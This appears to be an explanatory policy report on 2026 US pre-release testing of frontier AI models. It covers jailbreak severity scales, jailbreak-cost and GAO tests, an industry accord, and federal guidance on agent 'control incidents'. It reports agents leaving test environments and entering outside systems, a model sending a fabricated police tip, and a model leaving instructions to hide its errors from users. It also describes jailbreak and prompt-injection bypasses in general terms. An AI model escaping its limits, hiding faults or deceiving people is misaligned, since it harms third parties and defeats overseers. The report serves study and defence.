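| First release | 9 June | 26 June | 3 September |
| Government testing before public release | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes, according to Axios' source | Yes, according to Altman |
| Who tested | US officials, the UK institute, private firms | CAISI, the UK institute, private firms | The administration (agency not named), Irregular |
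| How long | Thousands of hours across all testers; dates unclear | CAISI's dates unclear; private testing of safeguards from 3 June | Unclear; at most 27 days if it began after 7 August |
| Access at launch | Fable 5 public; Mythos 5 for selected partners | About 20 organisations, then the public after 13 days | Selected organisations, then paying users within days |
| Government intervention | Export controls three days after launch, lifted after 18 days | Request to limit the launch | No changes requested, according to Brockman |
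| What the developer published | Its own account of the safeguard tests, later CAISI's verdict at second hand | System card with the UK institute's and private testers' findings | System card with Irregular's findings |

Launch documents do not reliably show whether the government reviewed a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a detailed safety statement published on 1 September, does not mention testing by the US government, but Altman confirmed the review a day later. Launch documents may also be incomplete for the later releases from OpenAI (GPT-6.2), Anthropic (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), Google (Gemini 4), Meta (Muse Wonder) and xAI. The developers' standing arrangements with the government show where officials could arrange an early test, but not whether they did so.

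| Developer | Testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026 | Expected position under the August framework, from press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably included |
| Anthropic | Yes, plus its June promise of expanded early access | Probably included |
| Google | Yes | Probably included |
| Meta | Not among the five developers with agreements | Might not have to take part |
| xAI | Yes | Might not have to take part (reported of its parent, SpaceX) |

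Meta had the loosest known ties to the testers. This could be a fair way to apply a capability threshold if Meta's models were well behind the leading models at hacking. It would be harder to defend if Meta's models caught up and the arrangements stayed the same.

### What capability can explain

Capability explains fairly well which models attracted attention. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, and in CAISI's July assessment it scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The ExploitGym results in Astra's launch post allow a more direct comparison with Fable 5. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks in which a model gets a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack.

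| Model | ExploitGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |

With 869 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 30% is about three percentage points either way, so the gap between Sol and Fable 5 could be due to chance. OpenAI published the figures, and its rival's model may have been tested under different conditions from its own. The figures still support the official view that the two June models belonged in the same class.

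Other tests suggest that Sol was a smaller improvement. Irregular found its hacking ability equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's. The UK institute found a larger difference. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. An official who read only Irregular's results might have seen no reason to hold the model back.

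Luna spent the same 13 days in preview as Sol, even though it scored lower on OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles than GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. Luna's capability therefore does not explain the restriction. The published accounts refer to a request about "GPT-5.6" as a whole. Officials may have wanted all three models held back, or OpenAI may have chosen to launch them together.

A rule based on capability alone would also fail to predict Astra's easier release. Astra was clearly stronger than Sol, but it was due to reach paying users within days of its first release. Brockman reported no requested changes, whereas Altman had earlier spoken of many.

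### What safeguards can explain

Astra's stronger protections may explain its smoother review. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage because OpenAI designed the jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, as it acknowledges in the system card. OpenAI had also spent several weeks strengthening protections before anyone outside the company got access. By September, officials also had a framework for the review.

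Differences in safeguards explain much less about why Fable 5 fared worse than GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's system card. Its testers often needed only hours, and some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as developing attacks. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the institute expected to find more like them. GPT-5.6 went on general sale nine days after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5.

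On the published evidence, officials were stricter with the model that had the better safeguard record. There are reasons to discount this. OpenAI gave the UK testers help that no real attacker would have, including the exact wording of its policies and a live view of what its classifiers flagged. Anthropic published only a favourable summary, whereas OpenAI published a finding that embarrassed it, and comparing the two can make the more candid developer look worse. Officials also saw CAISI's unpublished results for GPT-5.6, which may have been more reassuring.

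The companies also set different limits on the help their models could give. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, pointed out that the Fable 5 bypass amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that a model can hardly write secure code without knowing what makes code insecure. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 openly permits debugging and lets people use the model to look for flaws in code. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 through the bypass was therefore close to what an ordinary GPT-5.6 customer could ask for, though the one piece of attack code they obtained was not.

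OpenAI justified this approach by arguing that a serious attack takes many successful steps, so a jailbreak that yields one flaw does limited damage if later safeguards stop the attacker from turning it into an operation. Officials seem to have accepted that reasoning for GPT-5.6, or at least not to have blocked the launch over it. While its models were offline, Anthropic similarly argued that the Amazon findings had limited value. Commerce has not explained why one bypass justified export controls on Fable 5 when repeated universal jailbreaks did not keep GPT-5.6 off the market.

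Timing partly explains the difference in treatment. Fable 5 was already on sale worldwide, so officials could no longer ask Anthropic to limit its launch. OpenAI had also shown officials its model in advance and agreed to their requests, while Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 within ninety minutes. These differences concern the state of the launch and the companies' conduct, not the security of the models.

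On 26 June, more than 100 US companies and agencies could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while only about 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 with its full protections. OpenAI expected its list to grow the following week, and many of Anthropic's partners had used earlier Mythos models, so the gap may only reflect OpenAI's later start. Neither the administration nor OpenAI gave a criterion that would explain either number.

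### A general policy or a series of bargains

The request to OpenAI considerably weakened the theory that the administration had a problem with Anthropic alone, which had seemed possible for two weeks in June. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the request as the answer to whether Anthropic was being singled out or the whole industry faced a new policy. Axios' source gave the official version: "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." OpenAI had to wait despite its good relations with the White House, as would be expected under a policy based on capability.

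Others saw the government as making separate deals with developers. On 18 June, before the OpenAI request, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Axios' July report on GPT-5.6 again found officials and companies negotiating access in real time. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told Fortune that the informal system had "no consistent rules". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that without published criteria or an appeals process, officials could favour one company over another, and the disfavoured company would have no legal recourse.

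Officials applied something like a common threshold for holding models back, since each model they are known to have restricted had hacking abilities around the level of Mythos. They did not apply a common test for lifting the restrictions. They lifted Anthropic's through a letter that set conditions, and OpenAI's after the company made changes that it has not described. One restriction was also backed by criminal penalties, while none were stated for the other.

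The evidence of favouritism is weaker than the evidence of inconsistency. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day Astra came out. But that ban belongs to a separate dispute over military purchasing, and Lutnick had praised Anthropic's cooperation the day before. Two restricted launches from two companies also give little basis for inferring a motive. A Mythos-level model from Meta or xAI would be a better test, because a policy based on capability would cover it even if the developer had no comparable history of talks with the White House.

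## A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Both descriptions appear in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anthropic described how far the bypass reached and the administration described who had found it, but a third party could not tell from either description how much harm an attacker could do with the bypass, or whether that was enough to justify withdrawing the model.

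When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. Academic tests did not fill the gap. Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that most record only whether a model complied with a harmful request, not how harmful the answer was.

### What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block

A jailbreak is only as serious as the behaviour it unlocks. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests.

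| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
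| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, studying how malware works | Allow |

Finding software flaws falls into two of these categories, depending on what rival models can do. If many models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that defenders can fix it. If only Fable 5 could find it, the classifiers should block the request. A request can therefore change category when another company releases a better model. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

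High-risk requests are difficult because a hired tester and a criminal may type the same words. Anthropic says they differ in who is asking and what authorisation they have. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases refusals on the content of the request and lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept. Its tests suggest that this would make frontier models' refusals more consistent, but the approach would not establish whether the person asking has permission to attack the system.

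### The four axes of the draft scale

In the same July post, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it called an early draft. The company was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners from Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with defenders. The first two of the scale's four axes cover what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and the other two cover how soon it could cause real damage.

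| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if the attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | 4 if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try and the model does most of the work |
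| Discoverability | 0 if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if the technique is public or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps experts and not only novices. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist many tries but produces an attack no human expert could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output also reduces capability gain, because if only a few of the model's answers work, the attacker may still need an expert to pick them out.

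Let G, B, E and D be the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table. The calculation then has three steps:

1. If G = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops.
2. Otherwise, the total G + B + E + D falls into a band that gives a provisional level.
3. The final level can be higher than the provisional level but never lower.

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples, including a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless exercise of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

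Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, though Anthropic gives no exact multiple. If each step tripled the harm, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them, and the risk from a jailbreak is plausibly the harm from each use, times the number of targets, times the number of people who can use it. The special rule in step 1 also makes sense, because a product is zero when any factor is zero. Without that rule, adding the scores would still give a positive total to a famous, easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new.

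Adding also lets one axis make up for another. A jailbreak with a very dangerous but narrow result could get the same total as a mild one that everybody knows about. Anthropic deals with this by allowing assessors to raise the level, and gives three examples of when they might:

- The jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
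- Nobody can fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak is materially worse in combination with others that remain open.

Treating the calculated level as a floor stops a developer from working out a high score and then arguing it down before a launch. The developer can still influence the scores that go into the sum, especially whether capability gain is scored as zero. Officials could raise a minor jailbreak to critical without breaking the rules, because the list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended, but they would have to give a reason.

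The draft does not specify the level at which a developer must withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned to have a team monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures cover Anthropic's own response, and a government that accepted every score could still disagree about how to respond.

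### Why the same output can score lower later

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find the flaw at different times.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
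| Capability gain | A major advantage for an attacker | 0 |
| CJS level | Set by all four axes | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing both times, but by now the attacker could do as well with an ordinary scanner.

This avoids blaming a developer for help that attackers could easily get elsewhere, but it also means the score can fall without anyone becoming safer. If a rival released an equally capable hacking model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would score lower because attackers could use the rival's model instead. Attackers as a whole would still be better off. The scale measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, and a government may care more about the total danger.

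The choice of comparison was a known problem before the dispute over Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question that might need a common approach across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023.

### The Amazon bypass on the CJS scale

The scores below are an unofficial reading of the published facts, and neither Anthropic nor the government has endorsed them.

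| Axis | Published facts | Unofficial reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code | 0 for these results |
| Breadth | Amazon's researchers found a number of flaws and got exploit code for one of them | Above 0 but probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | They succeeded within two days of the launch, but got only one piece of exploit code | Uncertain |
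| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately; according to CNAS, several other companies reportedly jailbroke the model too | Uncertain |

On this reading, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes. That is convenient for Anthropic, which argued in June that other models could do the same things and then drafted a scale that first tests whether they can.

The score could reasonably be higher, because Anthropic's tests did not show what the technique could do on harder tasks. If it unlocked some of the hacking ability that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, the score would rise above zero and the other axes would count. Discoverability would then be hard to score, because a technique can be confidential but easy for others to find independently.

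CAISI or the NSA could settle most of this by testing the Amazon technique on tasks that Fable 5 can do without its classifiers and weaker models cannot do at all. If the technique failed on all of them, the case for a shutdown would be very weak. While the model was still offline, CNAS proposed a similar process in which the two agencies would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other developers' models before rating it.

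### What carries over from software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws a score from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Companies and governments use it to compare flaws in products they did not make. An equivalent for AI would let Commerce and a developer rate a jailbreak on the same scale, even if they disagreed about the score.

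A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so it does not fall when better tools appear. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reported that Log4Shell scored 10.0, the maximum. The flaw keeps that score even though every scanner can now detect it. The CVSS score indicates that an unpatched system is in danger. A CJS score measures how much a developer's model adds to that danger, so the two scores can differ completely and both be correct.

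Software flaws are also easier to fix than jailbreaks. A good patch removes a flaw, but a new classifier may only reduce how often a jailbreak works, and someone can rephrase the request. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of AI guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If that is right, a standard for safeguards has to specify an acceptable level of failure.

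The newsletter's main warning is against relying on such scores alone. For years, federal agencies and much of private industry set repair deadlines largely by CVSS severity. Research the newsletter cites found that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because the score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision tree that takes such circumstances into account. A jailbreak scale could lead officials into the same mistake, because none of the four CJS axes covers where the model is used, and the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

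Raters also have to agree. Analysts often give the same software flaw different CVSS scores, and capability gain may be harder to judge, since it requires knowing what every other tool can do. One common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If two raters gave the same CJS level to 70% of jailbreaks and chance alone would produce 40%, κ would be 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Those figures are invented, and Anthropic is not known to have published any real ones. Without them, a developer's CJS-1 and an official's CJS-3 could reflect the raters more than the jailbreak.

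### The Forum's version and other scales

In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers only cybersecurity, and it aims to give all developers a common method, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

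Its four axes closely match Anthropic's, but each runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a severity rating, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up a likelihood rating. Together, these give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating, which reduces the main problem with a simple sum. A jailbreak that adds little capability cannot be rated critical just because it is famous and easy to use.

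The two scales also define the top capability score differently. Anthropic gives its highest score for output that matches or speeds up an expert. The Forum gives a 3 when the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could without safeguards. For Fable 5, the natural comparison is Mythos 5, so the Forum's definition is closer to what worried officials in June. A rating of 0 means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its normal policies and security procedures, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

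CNAS had proposed four other axes in June:

- universality, or how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on
- depth, or whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself
- unlocks, or how dangerous the resulting material is compared with what was already available
- diffusion, or how many people can obtain or reproduce it

Depth is a useful addition, since a single bad answer is much less worrying than an AI agent that keeps working on an attack. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA do the rating, whereas Anthropic started with companies. CNAS wants stronger responses to greater risks, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, but does not say which rating calls for which response.

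An older scale shows how much the choice of axes matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives jailbreaks a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, R is the share of subjects on which it works, and F rates the output. 0DIN caps the counts at five vendors and 31 models. A jailbreak that completely bypassed the safeguards of one company's most dangerous model, and no other, would score about 6.5. One that worked on all 31 models, but on only half the subjects and with half the top rating for output, would score 7.0. 0DIN therefore rates a jailbreak as more serious if it works on many models, whereas the CJS scale rates it as less serious if other models can give the same help.

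The security foundation OWASP is developing a broader scale for AI vulnerabilities, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. People from NIST, the NSA, CISA and Anthropic are among its founding members. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale belongs there, because companies should not own the system that rates their products. That is a fair objection to both the CJS scale and the Forum's framework, although the newsletter's author is also a founding member of the OWASP project. No federal agency is known to have adopted any of these scales.

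### How hard it is to find a jailbreak

Even with a perfect severity scale, officials could not tell whether a model is ready for release, because the scale rates only jailbreaks that someone has already found. They also need to know how much effort it takes to find a serious one.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures that effort in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes its July tests of four models. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, using publicly documented techniques. The tests covered five areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

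| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It is the closest thing so far to a public pass-or-fail test of one model's safeguards. FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure, and the results support this. If no attack succeeds in 1,000 random tries, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but skilled testers do not attack at random. The UK institute's testers had already found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from Sol,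 and calls for better channels for outside researchers to report such findings.

Results also go out of date quickly. CNAS writes that in January 2026 a set of Anthropic defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. A month later the UK institute developed a much stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. CNAS adds that, according to Fable 5's model card, the institute got past that model's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks. CNAS does not call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, so Anthropic's June statement that nobody had found a universal one may still be correct. But the finding narrows the gap between Fable 5's safeguard record and GPT-5.6's.

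A model could pass any jailbreak test by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each of more than 1,000 hostile prompts with a similar harmless one, and scores harmful answers and needless refusals separately. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much a model's safety rating drops under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in normal use.

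The newest public comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. An earlier Google model had done poorly in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. Google may have improved its safeguards since then, but the two tests also measure different weaknesses, so a standard would have to specify which weaknesses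 count. The tracker also found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with only a few attempts would miss.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. It published the results on 18 November. Investigators used two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to each. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that they used the consumer versions available at the time.

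Safeguards on all four platforms responded, for example by refusing requests or removing information. Investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported. They then combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience into plans, which the GAO checked with experts and judged largely viable. There were mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

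These tests are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards on all four products in spring 2026, but they cannot show which product was safest. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that the GAO ran only one test per model. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. Platforms in different scenarios also had different tasks, so a worse result might only reflect the difficulty of the task. The GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan, and it agreed with Anthropic that the tests did not support comparisons.

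Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches, which is the same issue as capability gain on the CJS scale. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra to rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but the GAO did not check this result.

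Neither the CJS scale nor the Forum's framework would apply to the GAO's bombing scenario, because both are limited to cybersecurity. CNAS's axes also cover other dangers, but rating what a jailbreak unlocks would require comparing it with existing sources, which the GAO did not do.

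## Industry commitments, federal guidance and outside assessors

Jailbreak scales deal with people who misuse a model, but in the summer of 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without being told to. These agents use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three responses followed in the autumn: an accord between Trump and six companies, federal practices for handling such incidents, and agreements that put outside researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

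### The agent incidents of 2026

According to the newsletter AI Central, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar case involving Muse Spark 1.1.

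In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with a partner left machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

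Developers were often slow to notice or report what had happened. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump on 29 September, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The 308-word accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of controls and audits.

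| Layer | What the company should do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and keep them from hacking other systems | What level of risk is too high |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team must be |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | How often, and whether the public sees the results |
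| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Whether the committee can stop a release |

The third layer comes closest to a common standard, but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose two companies have monitors that are meant to stop dangerous actions by agents. **The figures are invented.**

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of dangerous actions stopped | 99% | 60% |
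| Actual share stopped | 97% | 65% |
| Working as intended? | No | Yes |
| Dangerous actions missed per 1,000 | 30 | 350 |

Company B passes its audit even though its monitor misses more than eleven times as many dangerous actions. An auditor would need to use the same target and the same test for both companies to compare them. Kumari notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

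The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually fill that gap. Anthropic had already promised in June to work towards a common industry standard. But the accord sets no date for the meetings, and no standard from them was publicly known by early December.

AI Central points out that the accord uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines or penalties. The signatories are firmer in the closing lines, where they say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that never appointed an auditor would therefore break its word, but one that took two years to do so could still claim to comply. No government office checks compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally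 binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are known to have both signed the accord and made a testing agreement with CAISSI.

OpenAI has taken the clearest step under the accord. In November, it said its new outside assessments supported its accord commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On the day the accord was signed, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. He announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, and it is unclear whether this was the committee he meant.

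### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued a voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

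An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system and need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples of harm include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment. The table applies the definition to four hypothetical events, which the agencies have not classified.

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
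|---|---|---|
| During a hacking test, an agent leaves the test network and enters another company's server | Control incident | The agent went beyond its task |
| Testers leave an internet connection open by mistake, but the agent does not use it | Near-miss | The agent could foreseeably have got out |
| An agent obeys hidden commands on a web page and sends out private data | Neither | An attacker directed the action |
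| A customer jailbreaks a model and obtains attack code | Neither | The customer asked for the code |

By this reading, the Amazon bypass of Fable 5 would not have been a control incident. A developer could follow all ten practices and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

The agencies group the practices into five stages. National Law Review, a legal news site, summarises the later stages in detail.

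| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisational and staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; route network traffic through a monitored gateway; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Plant "canaries", which reveal that an agent has gone out of bounds; attack the monitors to find gaps |
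| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Shutting down undesired activity | Keep tamper-resistant logs; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Tell organisations whose systems the agent compromised; share near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

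Much of this is established security practice. The guide ties many of its recommendations to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which covers managing security risks in general. For example, limiting an agent's access corresponds to control PR.AA-05. The agencies also build on SP 800-61r3, NIST's recommendations for responding to security incidents. A company that already uses these documents can therefore see which of its existing controls apply to agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the guide draws on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models.

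Recovery after a training incident has less precedent. Correcting a model during training can change its behaviour in unexpected ways and, unlike a patch to an ordinary program, may teach it to hide its faults. The agencies therefore advise developers to recover without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect. Concealment is a practical concern, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

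The Mitiga executive objects that the guide is written for laboratories and leaves out the organisations their agents break into. This is only partly fair, since practice 8 calls for developers to notify affected parties, including those that were not the agent's final target. But later notification does not help a hospital or a software company spot an agent in its systems. The executive also criticises the guide for omitting digital identities and access tokens from its list of what to monitor. This seems a more serious gap, because agents use them to act in other organisations' systems.

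No agency checks whether a developer follows the practices, but the guide recommends outside auditors. Developers must still make any reports that existing law requires, but sharing further details with CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary.

The practices apply to organisations, but one calls for something close to a decision about a particular model. Senior leaders should start or resume a training run, test or deployment only if they find the risk acceptable, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the leaders decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, and one risk assessment can cover several runs.

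Two developers' incident counts would not be comparable under these practices, because the agencies tell each organisation to set its own severity scores and have left work on common scores for later. Even basic counts differ. California's attorney general cited 80 incidents at OpenAI alone in a November lawsuit against the company, while the Mitiga executive counted more than 80 across four companies.

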